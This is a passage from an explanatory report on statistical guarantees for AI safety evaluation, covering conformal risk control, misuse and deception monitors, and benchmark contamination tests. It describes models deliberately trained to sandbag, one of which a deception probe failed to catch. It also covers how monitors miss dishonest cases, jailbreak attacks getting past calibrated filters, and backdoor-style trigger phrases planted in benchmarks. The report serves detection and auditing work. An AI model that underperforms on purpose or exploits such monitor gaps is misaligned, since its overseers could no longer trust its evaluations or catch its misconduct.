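Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply it to an agent that operates a phone. A separate model scores the risk of each proposed tap or swipe, and the system carries out the action only if the score is at or below a cut-off $\tau$. The loss $L_i(\tau)$ is 1 if action $i$ is harmful and the system would carry it out, and 0 otherwise. They choose the largest $\tau$ for which

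$$\frac{1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau)}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

Adding 1 covers the worst case, in which the next action is harmful and gets through. With 999 labelled actions and a limit of 1%, the cut-off can let through at most nine harmful ones. If the actions are exchangeable, the chance that the next proposed action is harmful and gets carried out is then at most 1%, on average over calibration sets.

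Feng and colleagues describe this as a limit on the share of autonomous actions that are harmful, but the formula counts all proposed actions, including those the system blocks. If the system carried out only one in ten proposed actions, a 1% budget would allow 10% of those it carried out to be harmful.

Learn-then-Test guarantees that the setting the developer chooses meets a target error rate, except with a failure probability that she picks. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) presents the method as a set of hypothesis tests. For each candidate setting, the null hypothesis is that its true error rate is above the target, and the developer may use any setting whose null she rejects. The loss does not have to rise or fall steadily from one setting to the next, so the candidates can be different prompts or combinations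 of filters.

Suppose a developer tests ten candidate settings on 500 labelled cases, with a target error rate of 5% and a failure probability of 10%. The simplest correction for running ten tests is to require a p-value of at most 0.01 from each, so a setting passes only if it makes at most 13 errors, or 2.6%. With a single candidate, the developer could accept 18 errors. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) avoids the correction by testing cut-offs in a fixed order, starting with the strictest, and stopping at the first failure.

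A system can meet some error targets only by withholding many answers. If a model gets 24% of its answers wrong and the target is 10%, the system must withhold at least $(0.24 - 0.10)/(1 - 0.10)$, or 15.6%, of them, even if it could identify the wrong answers perfectly. Real scores identify wrong answers less reliably. With the most successful of three statistical bounds, Kotte certified only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and strict target.

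### A worked application: screening email

Conformal methods most directly support the claim that a misuse classifier or deception probe rarely flags innocent cases. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested such a claim on three classifiers that look for phishing and spam. The researchers calibrated the classifiers on 2,000 legitimate emails with a target false-alarm rate of 1%, then tested them on 3,911 other legitimate emails and 4,080 malicious ones. For comparison, they also tuned a cut-off in the ordinary way on separate validation data.

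| Classifier | False alarms, tuned cut-off | Detected, tuned cut-off | False alarms, conformal | Detected, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The conformal cut-off kept all three below the target, but GPT-4o missed almost half of the malicious emails. It gave only ten distinct scores, so many emails were tied. A cut-off has to flag all the emails with a given score or none of them, and lowering it to the next score would have flagged too many legitimate ones. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o produced finer scores and raised detection to 73.2%, with 0.5% false alarms.

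The comparison probably overstates the conformal method's advantage. The validation data contained 1,705 legitimate emails, so a cut-off with a true false-alarm rate of 4% should have flagged about 68 of them. It is very unlikely to have flagged 17 or fewer, the number a 1% target allows, by chance. The tuning procedure probably mishandled the ties, and a more careful one might have found the same cut-off as the conformal method. The conformal method adds a proof that its rule works on average, even with ties.

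In the same experiment, the false-alarm rate varied between calibration sets. When Bista and colleagues recalibrated BERT on random subsets of 100 emails, its false-alarm rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. With subsets of 1,000, the standard deviation was 0.2 points.

The base rate matters here too. If 2% of emails were malicious, about 22% of the emails that BERT flagged would be legitimate.

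### What the guarantee leaves out: missed cases

A monitor that assigned suspicion scores at random would satisfy the conformal guarantee, but it would flag only 5% of dishonest transcripts, the same rate as for honest ones.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes an exercise in which one team tried to detect models that another team had trained to underperform. Deception probes gave a clear signal on one model, Cedar, with high probe scores across many evaluations. On another model, Oak, the probe scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when the testers supplied the password that unlocked its full ability. Calibrating Oak's probe on honest transcripts would have limited false alarms, but it could not have made the probe detect the sandbagging.

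Mislabelled transcripts in the calibration set can also cause the test to miss dishonest cases. If five of the 99 "honest" transcripts are dishonest and have the five highest scores, a new transcript must score higher than at least one of them to trigger an alarm. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that such contamination usually makes the test too cautious. However, the false-alarm rate can rise above its nominal level if the mislabelled transcripts have unusually low scores.

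To limit missed cases, the evaluator has to calibrate on bad cases instead. Zhang and colleagues do this for jailbreaks, which are attempts to persuade a model to break its safety rules over several turns of conversation. They calibrate on malicious conversations and halt any conversation whose score crosses the cut-off. The guarantee limits the share of attacks that succeed, but not how many harmless conversations the system halts.

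False alarms and missed attacks can both be rare only if the score separates attacks from harmless conversations well. When Zhang and colleagues set the cut-off to halt 5% of harmless conversations, between 3.4% and 47.2% of attacks got through, depending on the dataset. The 47.2% figure came from attacks written by people against a model that the researchers had instructed to be unusually compliant.

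A guarantee about attacks is also harder to maintain than one about honest users, because it requires future attacks to be exchangeable with the calibration attacks, and attackers look for methods that the calibration set lacks. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated on some attack strategies and tested on others, the guaranteed limit held in most cases but not all.

### Selecting outputs that meet a standard

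Conformal methods can also select the model outputs that people may use without checking. The null for each output is that it falls short of the standard, so a false positive means approving a bad output. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) starts with reference outputs that experts have judged. It uses some of these to train a predictor of quality and the rest for calibration. The p-value of a new output depends on how many failing calibration outputs have a predicted quality at least as high.

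A standard procedure for handling many p-values then picks the outputs to approve. It limits the false discovery rate, which here is the expected share of approved outputs that fail the standard. A hospital could use this to decide which AI-written radiology reports go straight to doctors. "Alignment" in the title means only that an output meets the chosen standard, which for radiology reports was agreeing with a radiologist's report on at least 12 of 14 labels.

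On trivia questions with a 5% limit, the method approved about half of the acceptable answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat and almost none from the weaker OPT-13B. A few hundred reference answers were enough for fairly high power. Approving answers based only on the models' stated confidence let through too many wrong ones.

The p-value in Conformal Alignment gives a weaker guarantee than the one for honest transcripts. Suppose 40 of 199 calibration outputs fail the standard, and two of those 40 have a predicted quality at least as high as the new output's. Conformal Alignment adds the new output to those two and divides by all 200 outputs, which gives $p = 3/200$, or 1.5%. The probability that an output both fails and gets a p-value this low is at most 1.5%. If failures are rare, that probability is low even when the predictor detects few of them.

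*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025), which decides when to accept a model's labels, compares each new case only with the calibration cases that the model got wrong. In the example, that would give $p = 3/41$, or 7.3%. This p-value limits the chance that a failing output is approved, which is the usual meaning of a false-positive rate.

Other successors select more outputs or work in real time. In question-answering experiments, *ACS* (2025) approved substantially more of the acceptable answers than the original selection method under the same error limit. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) handles answers that arrive one at a time, and it kept the average share of bad selections below its limit at every step checked. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) also works in real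 time, and updates its calibration set as the true quality of earlier answers becomes known.

### When the cases are whole models

An evaluator testing whether a model is sandbagging might use models known to be honest as the calibration set. She would give each model one suspicion score and rank the new model's score among theirs. With $n$ honest models, the p-value cannot go below $1/(n+1)$, however suspicious the new model looks. She therefore needs at least 19 honest models to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01.

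With only 19 calibration scores, the cut-off is the highest score, and the false-alarm rate follows a Beta(1, 19) distribution. The rate averages 5%, but it has a 13.5% chance of being above 10%.

Randomization can get around the lower limit on the p-value. If the new model scores higher than all of nine honest models, the ordinary p-value is 0.10. A randomized test instead draws the p-value uniformly between 0 and 0.10, so it falls below 0.05 half the time. The false-positive rate is correct, but the verdict again depends on chance. *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (Deng and Fu, 2026) shows that randomization can produce discoveries when ordinary conformal tests cannot, but that it does not generally replace a larger calibration sample.

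The main problem is that a new frontier model is not exchangeable with older ones, and adding more models would not solve it. A new model is usually more capable, and its developer may have trained it differently. If the suspicion score rose a little with each generation because stronger models write longer and more complicated answers, the newest of 20 honest models would always rank first. Its p-value would be 0.05, so a test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would flag every honest new model.

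## Can the order of a benchmark's questions show that a model trained on it?

Developers train language models on text from the web, which includes many benchmarks, usually as files of questions in a fixed order. A model that trained on such a file may have memorized part of the order, making question 18 easier to predict after question 17. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) built a contamination test on this effect in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*. They check whether a model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to random reshuffles of the same questions. The test only compares probabilities from the same model, so it doesn't need a calibration set of models that didn't train on the benchmark.

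### Ranking the published order

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives each one a probability based on the text before it. The log probability of a file is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, and it is higher when the text is easier to predict. An evaluator computes the log probability of the benchmark file with its questions in the published order, and then in, say, 99 random orders. The published order's rank among the 100 gives the p-value, as in any permutation test.

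The null hypothesis is that the model $\theta$ is independent of the benchmark $X$. The test also assumes that the questions are exchangeable, so that every order was equally likely to be the published one. If both are true, then for a random reordering $\pi$,

$$\log p_\theta(X) \overset{d}{=} \log p_\theta(X_\pi),$$

where the symbol means "has the same distribution as". A clean model may still favour some orders, such as those that put similar questions together. But nothing in its training links those preferences to the published order, which is therefore equally likely to hold any rank. Fisher's tea experiment relied on the same argument when it allowed his colleague any habits of guessing she liked.

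This version gives an exact guarantee, but very small p-values take a lot of compute. The model has to process the whole benchmark again for every shuffle, so a p-value of one in a billion would require about a billion passes.

### Splitting the file into shards

Oren and colleagues therefore proposed a second version, which cuts the file into $r$ consecutive blocks, or shards. The evaluator shuffles the questions only within each shard $S_i$ and computes how far the published order exceeds the average shuffle:

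$$s_i = \log p_\theta(S_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p_\theta(\pi_j S_i).$$

If the model is clean and the questions are exchangeable, these differences average zero. She then applies a one-sided t-test to the $r$ differences. Suppose she cuts 1,000 questions into 50 shards of 20, and the published order scores 2 units higher on average, with a standard deviation of 5 across shards. The t-statistic is $2/(5/\sqrt{50})$, or about 2.8, and the p-value is about 0.003.

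The t-test relies on the kind of approximation that permutation tests avoid. The proof shows only that the false-positive rate approaches its nominal level as the sample grows, and it assumes that the questions are independent draws from one distribution, a stronger condition than exchangeability. In the paper's experiments, detection was best with 10 to 20 shards and poor with fewer than 10, probably because the t-test then has too little data.

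An evaluator could keep the shards and still have an exact test. She would save the log probability of each shard's published order and of its 50 shuffles. Under the null, each of those 51 values was equally likely to belong to the published order, independently of the other shards. She could therefore pick one value at random from each shard, add them up, and compare the total with the total for the published orders. Repeating this a million times requires no further queries to the model and allows p-values down to about one in a million.

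### Planting test sets in a training run

To find out how much contamination the test can detect, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on 20.2 billion tokens. Most of the text came from Wikipedia, and they mixed in ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. They shuffled each set before adding it, which guaranteed that the questions were exchangeable.

| Copies in the training data | Test sets | P-values, permutation test | P-values, sharded test |
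|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA | 0.10, 0.49, 0.54 | 0.16, 0.48, 0.46 |
| 10 | MNLI, TruthfulQA, Natural Questions | About 0.01 each | $2 \times 10^{-11}$, $3 \times 10^{-13}$, numerically zero |
| 50 | PIQA and two subjects from MMLU | About 0.01 each | Numerically zero |
| 100 | One subject from MMLU | About 0.01 | Numerically zero |

The permutation test used 100 shuffles, so 0.01 was the lowest p-value it could give. The sharded test gave far smaller p-values, but at the 5% level both tests detected the same seven sets and missed the same three.

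In a second model, trained with one to seven copies of each test set, the detection threshold was around four copies. In slides for a 2024 conference, Oren and colleagues gave a detection rate of about 50% for two to four copies, and called detection at low copy counts a major open problem. This rate is rough because the training mixture had only two test sets at each of these copy counts. The threshold may also be different for current models. They are larger, and larger models memorize more, but they also train on hundreds of times as much text, so a few copies of a benchmark make up a much smaller share of it.

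### Testing public models

Oren and colleagues then ran the sharded test on four public models: LLaMA2-7B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2 XL. They added a negative control (a model known not to have seen the benchmarks), BioMedLM, which trained only on biomedical text from PubMed. Testing the five models on seven benchmarks gave 35 p-values, and MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, gave three more.

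Among the 35, only Mistral-7B's result on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, had a p-value below 0.05. The reported value was 0.001. The simplest correction for running 38 tests multiplies this by 38, which gives 0.038, just under the 5% threshold. Because 0.001 is rounded, the unrounded value could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.0015 and the corrected value anywhere from 0.019 to 0.057, so the result may not pass after correction.

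The number of tests is debatable too. Leaving out the control's seven tests reduces it to 31. Counting each MMLU file separately for all five models raises it to about 320, and the corrected p-value to 0.32. Oren and colleagues describe the result as at the boundary of significance and don't present it as proof that Mistral-7B trained on ARC-Easy.

### Files that have an order of their own

The guarantee fails if a clean model can predict something from the order of the file. If the questions are numbered, for example, any competent model will assign a high probability to "18" after "17", so the published order will score as more probable than almost every shuffle. Adjacent duplicates have a similar effect because the second copy is easy to predict from the first. So does sorting by topic, because each question then helps predict the next. The test would then repeatedly flag clean models,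 and more shuffles would only make the false result look more certain.

On MMLU's European history and world history files, BioMedLM and GPT-2 XL both had p-values that were numerically zero, although BioMedLM had trained only on PubMed and GPT-2 is older than MMLU. The p-values were probably this low because many neighbouring history questions quote the same source passage.

Oren and colleagues dropped 14 of the 57 files because the test flagged at least one of these two models on them. They used Fisher's method to combine the p-values of the other 43 files into one. The combined p-value was 0.014 for LLaMA2-7B, 0.011 for Mistral-7B and 0.36 for Pythia-1.4B. Meta's own study of LLaMA 2 had also found mild contamination with MMLU.

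Filtering the files this way loses the guarantee, as Oren and colleagues acknowledge. The test needs exchangeable files, and the filter shows only that the order within each remaining file had no strong effect on two models. A slightly ordered file can pass the filter and still produce a low p-value for a model that is better at using the order. Fisher's method then adds up such small effects over 43 files. It also assumes that the p-values are independent, which may not be true here. The filter probably also removed some exchangeable files, since two controls tested at the 5% level would flag five or six of 57 such files by chance.

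### How far negative controls help

A low p-value from a control is strong evidence that the file has an order of its own, but an ordinary p-value is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the control may be unable to use the order. A control is probably most sensitive to order in the subjects it handles best. On MMLU's professional medicine file, BioMedLM's p-value was numerically zero and GPT-2 XL's was 0.002, while on US history BioMedLM's was 0.001 and GPT-2 XL's was numerically zero.

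In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) audited models that answer questions about medical images. LLaVA-OneVision had a p-value of 0.002 on PathVQA, a pathology benchmark, which suggested contamination. But one of their controls, BLIP-2, a general-purpose model with no documented training on medical benchmarks, had a p-value of 0.0016. Xu and colleagues concluded that the file's order was responsible, because it groups questions by the slide they came from. Their other control, InstructBLIP, had a p-value of 1.000, so an auditor who used only that control might have falsely accused LLaVA-OneVision of training on PathVQA.

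That 1.000 is a warning sign because it means the published order scored lower than practically every shuffle. If the questions are exchangeable, this should happen less than once in a thousand tests. The same thing happened on OmniMedVQA, where five models had p-values below 0.003 and BLIP-2 had 1.000. Xu and colleagues took this as their best evidence of contamination, with BLIP-2 as the clean control. But BLIP-2's result is also very unlikely under exchangeability, so the file probably has an order that affects all six models, though in different directions.

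This explanation is more likely because they scored each answer separately and then reshuffled the saved scores, so no question followed another in a model's input. A low p-value from such scores can show that they follow a pattern in the file, for instance because easy questions are grouped together, but not that a model has learned that question 18 follows question 17.

Adding a few more controls wouldn't restore the guarantee, for the same reasons that a handful of older honest models can't calibrate a test for sandbagging. The reliable solution is to shuffle the questions at random before publishing the benchmark, and to say so, as Oren and colleagues recommend. The test is then a randomization test, which is valid even if some questions share a passage or appear twice. A rejection is also stronger evidence that the model trained on the benchmark, because it could have learned a random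 order only from the published file or a copy of it.

*Excess Separability* (2026) similarly concludes that when a contamination test compares a benchmark with a set of reference questions, only random assignment makes the two sets exactly exchangeable. Questions written after the model's training cutoff are a poor reference set because their topics and vocabulary differ from the benchmark's.

### Contamination that leaves no trace in the order

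Even with a properly shuffled benchmark, the test detects only training on the questions in their published order. If a developer shuffles the questions again before training, the model can memorize every answer without learning the order. The test will also miss training on paraphrased questions, or on questions that appeared one at a time on separate web pages. It can't rule out training on a benchmark's sources either. For example, the passages in the reading benchmark SQuAD come from Wikipedia, and MMLU includes questions from professional exams.

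In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024), researchers deliberately contaminated models by training them on benchmarks, some of them translated. The order test detected the models trained on the original MathQA benchmark and a LLaMA model trained on a German version of MMLU, but missed all the other contaminated models. The MMLU detection is doubtful because so many of that benchmark's files list their questions in a non-random order.

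If the questions have been reshuffled, a test can instead use the order of the answer options within each question. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) computes a model's log probability for every order of the options, which means 24 orders for a question with four options. It flags the question if the most probable order is an extreme outlier. Models naturally prefer some orders, such as numbers from smallest to largest, and the method has no guaranteed false-positive rate.

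A variant of the test could give an exact p-value if the benchmark's creators had shuffled each question's four options at random. A model that had not trained on the benchmark would then assign the highest probability to the published order for one question in 24 on average, or about 42 questions in 1,000. An auditor could count how often the tested model does this and calculate the p-value from the binomial distribution.

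### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have mostly used the order test as a quick preliminary check. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) applied the sharded test to 14 models and four benchmarks. Only one of the 56 p-values was below 0.05 (0.044, for OLMo-7B on TruthfulQA), and the study counted it as a sign of contamination. If none of the models had trained on any of the benchmarks, about three p-values below 0.05 would be expected by chance.

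*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) applied the test to AdvBench, a safety benchmark of 520 harmful instructions. It tested eight models, with ten shards and 30 shuffles per shard, and found no significant results after correcting for the eight tests. The models may still have seen AdvBench, because the test can miss a single exposure. In the planted experiment, the model that had read the 500 OpenbookQA questions once had a p-value of 0.46.

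*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) is a larger comparison of contamination detectors. It covered 25 models but did not include the order test. The three methods it examined were correct in 201 of 335 cases. One of them, which compares the benchmark with reference questions, produced false positives when the two sets differed in style or content. The order test avoids that error because it compares different orderings of the same questions. The planted experiment remains the best evidence of the order test's power, but it used a far smaller model than evaluators now test.

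### Who can still run the test

The evaluator needs the log probability of a text she supplies, and OpenAI's public interfaces don't seem to provide it for current models. The older Completions interface did, but OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* labelled it "legacy" and said OpenAI had no plans to release new models on it. Of the three models that OpenAI's documentation lists for that interface, only davinci-002 and babbage-002 still return log probabilities of the input, because OpenAI stopped returning them for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

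Newer models return log probabilities only for the tokens they generate, if at all. A developer reports in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that the GPT-5.4 models give a value for each generated token but none for the alternatives. An evaluator can't use these values because she needs the probability of the benchmark's questions, not of the model's replies.

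She can still run the test on any model whose weights are public. Oren and colleagues checked 65 files on a 7-billion-parameter model in under 24 hours. For a closed model, she would need the developer to provide the log probabilities or run the test for her.

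## Are there stronger contamination tests, and what does a negative result mean?

The order test requires the probability that a model assigns to the benchmark's text, and it misses any training that broke up the published order. A benchmark's author can avoid both problems by making some random choices before release and recording them. A model that was never exposed to the benchmark can match those choices only by chance, and the author can calculate the probability of such a match.

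### Marker questions with random answers

*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) hides marker questions in a benchmark, much as banks hide dye packs among banknotes. Each marker question contains a trigger, an odd phrase such as "Find the hidden gem!". For each trigger, the benchmark's author picks one answer option at random and publishes it as the answer to every question containing that trigger. A model trained on the benchmark tends to learn this link, known in computer security as a backdoor, and then picks that option whenever the phrase appears.

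To audit a model, the author asks it the marker questions and notes which option it chooses most often for each trigger. A trigger counts as a match if that option is the one she drew. She needs only the model's answers, so the test also works on closed models.

With $B$ triggers and $K$ options, the number of matches for a clean model follows a binomial distribution:

$$P(\text{at least } t \text{ matches}) = \sum_{i=t}^{B} \binom{B}{i} \left(\frac{1}{K}\right)^i \left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{B-i}.$$

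Guessing habits don't matter, as in Fisher's tea experiment, because the author drew the answers at random. Each trigger has a $1/K$ chance of matching, independently of the others.

With eight triggers and ten options, a clean model has a 3.8% chance of three or more matches, so three are enough to reject the hypothesis that the model is clean at the 5% level. The chance of seven or more is about 7 in 10 million. With one trigger, the false-positive rate would be 10%. In the experiments, the clean versions of Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B both matched in the single-trigger test on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

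Cheng and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-7B. They trained a copy of each on the benchmark for one pass, with marker questions making up a tenth of the file. The table gives the results with eight triggers.

| Benchmark | Options | Matches, contaminated models | Matches, clean models | Chance of the weakest contaminated result in a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 8 for four models, 7 for Llama-3.1 | 0 or 1 | 0.000073% |
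| Big-Bench-Hard | 7 | 8 for all five | 0 or 1 | 0.000017% |
| Alpaca (open-ended) | 10 | 8 for four models, 4 for Llama-2 | 0 | 0.5% |

Alpaca has no answer options, so the researchers sorted replies into ten categories, nine defined by an opening phrase such as "I love questions like this!" and one for everything else. Llama-2 matched four of six triggers on Alpaca, and a clean model would match at least four with a probability of 0.127%. The last entry in the paper's table is 5.02%, but the paper's formula gives 0.502%.

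The author draws the random answers only once, so an unlucky draw could make many clean models that share a habit look contaminated. With a single trigger whose random answer is A, every model that defaults to A would look contaminated. Requiring seven matches out of eight makes this unlikely. Even if evaluators tested 1,000 clean models, the chance of wrongly flagging even one would be at most 0.07%.

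Power is less certain because it depends on how well the model learns the triggers, though it need not learn all of them. If it had an even chance of learning each of eight triggers, a test that requires three matches would still detect the contamination 91% of the time. But training for one pass on a benchmark alone is an easy case. When Cheng and colleagues mixed 1,500 MMLU-Pro questions with 5,200 from Big-Bench-Hard, the weakest result fell to five matches out of eight, which is still strong evidence. That mixture had only 1.6 million tokens, and they lacked the computing power to try billions. These results don't show whether a model would learn the triggers from one copy of the file in a full pretraining run.

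A developer can also defeat the test by deleting the trigger phrases, or by training on the questions without the published answers. And an author can't add markers to a benchmark that is already public.

### Publishing one version and keeping the others

An author can also randomize the wording of the questions. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) use a language model to rephrase every question several times. They publish one version, chosen at random, and keep the others private. A model trained on the public version should predict it better than the private ones. The test compares the public and private versions of each question by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text.

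The wording-comparison test was tried on a 1-billion-parameter model after further training on 6.7 billion tokens, which included one copy of each of four rephrased benchmarks. Each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the text. The p-values ranged from 0.0007 for MMLU down to 0.000007 for the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. By contrast, the order test failed to detect a single copy all three times in the planted experiment. The training setups differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that comparing wordings is much more sensitive.

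The rephrasing model also adds a watermark. A secret key splits the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" tokens, with a new split for each context, and the model favours the green ones. Using a different key for each version makes the versions differ more. Without watermarks, the same experiment gave p-values between 0.0014 and 0.02.

The test has to compare the public version with other rephrasings, not with the original questions. Language models tend to score model-written text higher, so they may score a rephrasing they have never seen above a human original. Rastogi and colleagues found that a classifier that only counts words could easily separate originals from rephrasings on four of five benchmarks, but could not distinguish rephrasings with different keys better than chance.

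Their t-test is only approximate, and it treats the questions as independent even though one key is chosen at random for the whole benchmark. If that key happened to produce wording to which models assign higher probability, every question would be biased in the same direction. To check for this, they applied the public keys to questions the model had not trained on, and found no p-value below 0.15 on the four benchmarks. A benchmark author could remove the problem by randomly choosing the public version of each question separately, then repeating those draws on a computer to get an exact p-value. With one draw for the whole benchmark and nine private versions, an exact p-value can't go below 1/10.

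*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) needs no private versions because it tests for the watermark itself. The test feeds the published questions to the suspect model and records which token it predicts at each position. A clean model bases its prediction on the words so far, and the key colours that token at random, so half the predictions should be green. A model that has memorized the watermarked text predicts too many green tokens. The test counts each context only once, because a repeated context has the same split and adds no new randomness.

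Sander and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens with varying amounts of contamination. The p-value was about 0.001 when contamination raised accuracy on ARC-Easy by 5%, and near 0.5 for clean models. They call the p-value an upper bound on the probability that the model is clean, which is a common misreading of p-values.

The signal is stronger in fine-tuning, where each text has more influence. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) reports a p-value of $10^{-5}$ when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples carried a watermark.

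Both ways of testing for rephrased questions need access to the model's predictions, so for a closed model the developer would have to help. Rephrasing can also change a benchmark's difficulty. On a sample of MMLU, it raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 38% to 42%, whether or not the rephrased questions carried a watermark.

### Withholding half of the questions

The simplest design leaves the questions unaltered. The benchmark's author writes twice as many as she needs, splits them at random, publishes one half and keeps the other private. If the model hasn't trained on the published half, the two halves are exchangeable, and a permutation test can compare its accuracy on them. The test doesn't require log probabilities.

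Suppose a model would get 60% of the questions right without contamination, and contamination raises this to 65% on the published half. With 1,000 questions in each half, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects the difference about 75% of the time. With 200 in each half, this falls to 27%. Testing a closed model also sends the withheld questions to its developer, so the author needs an agreement that the developer won't train on them.

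If the benchmark is already public, someone can write a twin for it afterwards. GSM1k is such a twin for GSM8K, matched on the share of people who solve each question, the number of steps and the size of the answers. *Excess Separability* classes such twins as only approximately exchangeable, since the questions may still differ in ways nobody thought to match.

### Why "unseen" texts make poor controls

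Most benchmarks have neither markers nor a twin, so auditors have often compared them with texts that the model can't have seen, usually ones written after its training ended. Many such audits use membership inference, an attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) shows that evaluations of membership inference can be badly flawed. It tried to separate the "seen" texts from the "unseen" ones in eight datasets used for such evaluations, without consulting any model. On all eight, this worked better than the best published method that did consult one.

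In the WikiMIA dataset, for example, the seen texts are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the unseen texts are pages about events after the start of 2023. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best published method identified 43.2% of the seen texts. Looking for dates in the text identified 52.3%, and a classifier that counts words identified 94.7%.

Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Das and colleagues compared research papers from February and March 2023. The March papers were about 25 times more likely to contain either "GPT-4", a model released that month, or a tag from the template of a conference with a March deadline. A word-based rule still slightly outperformed the best published method on these papers, though both identified fewer than 3% of the seen texts at a 1% false-positive rate.

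A small p-value from such a comparison therefore shows that the two sets of texts differ, which the auditor could have learned without using the model. More texts would only make the p-value smaller.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection. The relevant false-positive rate is how often the test would flag a model that had *not* trained on the text in question. Measuring it would mean retraining the model many times without that text, which is impossible for an outsider and too expensive for almost anyone. Running the test on other unseen texts doesn't measure this rate. Suppose half of all models that had not trained on a particular text would still predict it easily, but none would easily predict any other unseen text. A test that flags easily predicted texts would then be wrong about half of those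 models on that text, but its false-positive rate on the other texts would be zero.

Unpublished drafts of the same text don't solve the problem either. They are usually less polished than the final version, and publication changes what else is on the web. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign that name a higher probability than the others on the list, because it would have trained on reviews and encyclopedia articles about the books.

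This second point matters less to a safety evaluator than to a copyright lawyer. If a model learned a benchmark's answers from a forum discussion, its score is inflated even if the developer removed the benchmark itself from the training data. But the evaluator shouldn't then accuse the developer of training on the benchmark file.

Zhang and colleagues accept evidence from watermarks and random strings planted in a text to show that a model trained on it. For example, a news site could add a random nine-digit number to an article and conclude that a model trained on the article if the model ranks that number among the most probable 1% of all nine-digit numbers. This test has a false-positive rate of at most 1%. Zhang and colleagues also accept a long passage that the model reproduces word for word, since this is very unlikely to happen by chance.

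An auditor could instead try to measure the difference in wording between the texts and subtract it. *Excess Separability* describes a method that does this with classifiers that read a model's internal activations, estimating how much of the separation comes from wording alone. But that estimate varied across random splits of the data, with a standard deviation 1.3 to 1.6 times that of the null distribution used for the test. Accounting for this uncertainty raised the only significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745, and the result was inconclusive. The method also failed to detect contamination in models that researchers had contaminated on purpose.

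The 25-model study by Zarzecki and colleagues tested three audit methods, including on realistic benchmarks, and 201 of 335 audit outcomes were correct. One of the methods, LLM Dataset Inference, combines many weak signs that text was in the training data and compares a suspect set with a reference set. It worked well on Pythia models, for which random splits of the training corpus exist. It detected 12 of 16 cases of real training and cleared all 16 held-out sets.

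For OLMo 2, a model family with public training data, the reference set was each benchmark's own test questions. The method detected training on GSM8K at all three model sizes, but it also flagged the training questions of MMLU and DROP, a reading benchmark, at all three sizes, although OLMo 2 had trained on neither. The training and test questions in these two benchmarks probably differ in difficulty or style. The method was right in 12 of 18 cases, whereas always answering that the model had not trained on the questions would have been right in 15.

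Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, another of the methods, uses a language model to generate the reference texts. With 2,000 texts from each source, about the size of a benchmark, the model couldn't produce convincing imitations, and 12 of 32 outcomes were correct. With a model trained on almost the whole source, 23 of the 32 were correct. The third method, CoDeC, gave similar scores to the parts of a dataset that a model had trained on and the parts it hadn't.

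### How many questions an audit needs

Many of the wrong outcomes were misses, and an auditor would like to know beforehand how likely a miss is. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work this out from two quantities. The exposed fraction $\alpha$ is the share of the benchmark's questions that the model saw in training. (It is not the significance level here.) The efficacy $e$ of a score says how well that score separates seen from unseen questions:

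$$e = \frac{|\text{average score of seen questions} - \text{average score of unseen questions}|}{\text{standard deviation of unseen questions' scores}}.$$

If 10% of the questions are seen, the benchmark's average score moves by only 10% of the gap between seen and unseen questions. With $m$ questions, the standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{m}$, so the shift amounts to $\alpha e \sqrt{m}$ standard errors. For a one-sided test at the 5% level to have 80% power, the shift must be about $1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49$ standard errors, and therefore

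$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.49}{\alpha e}\right)^2.$$

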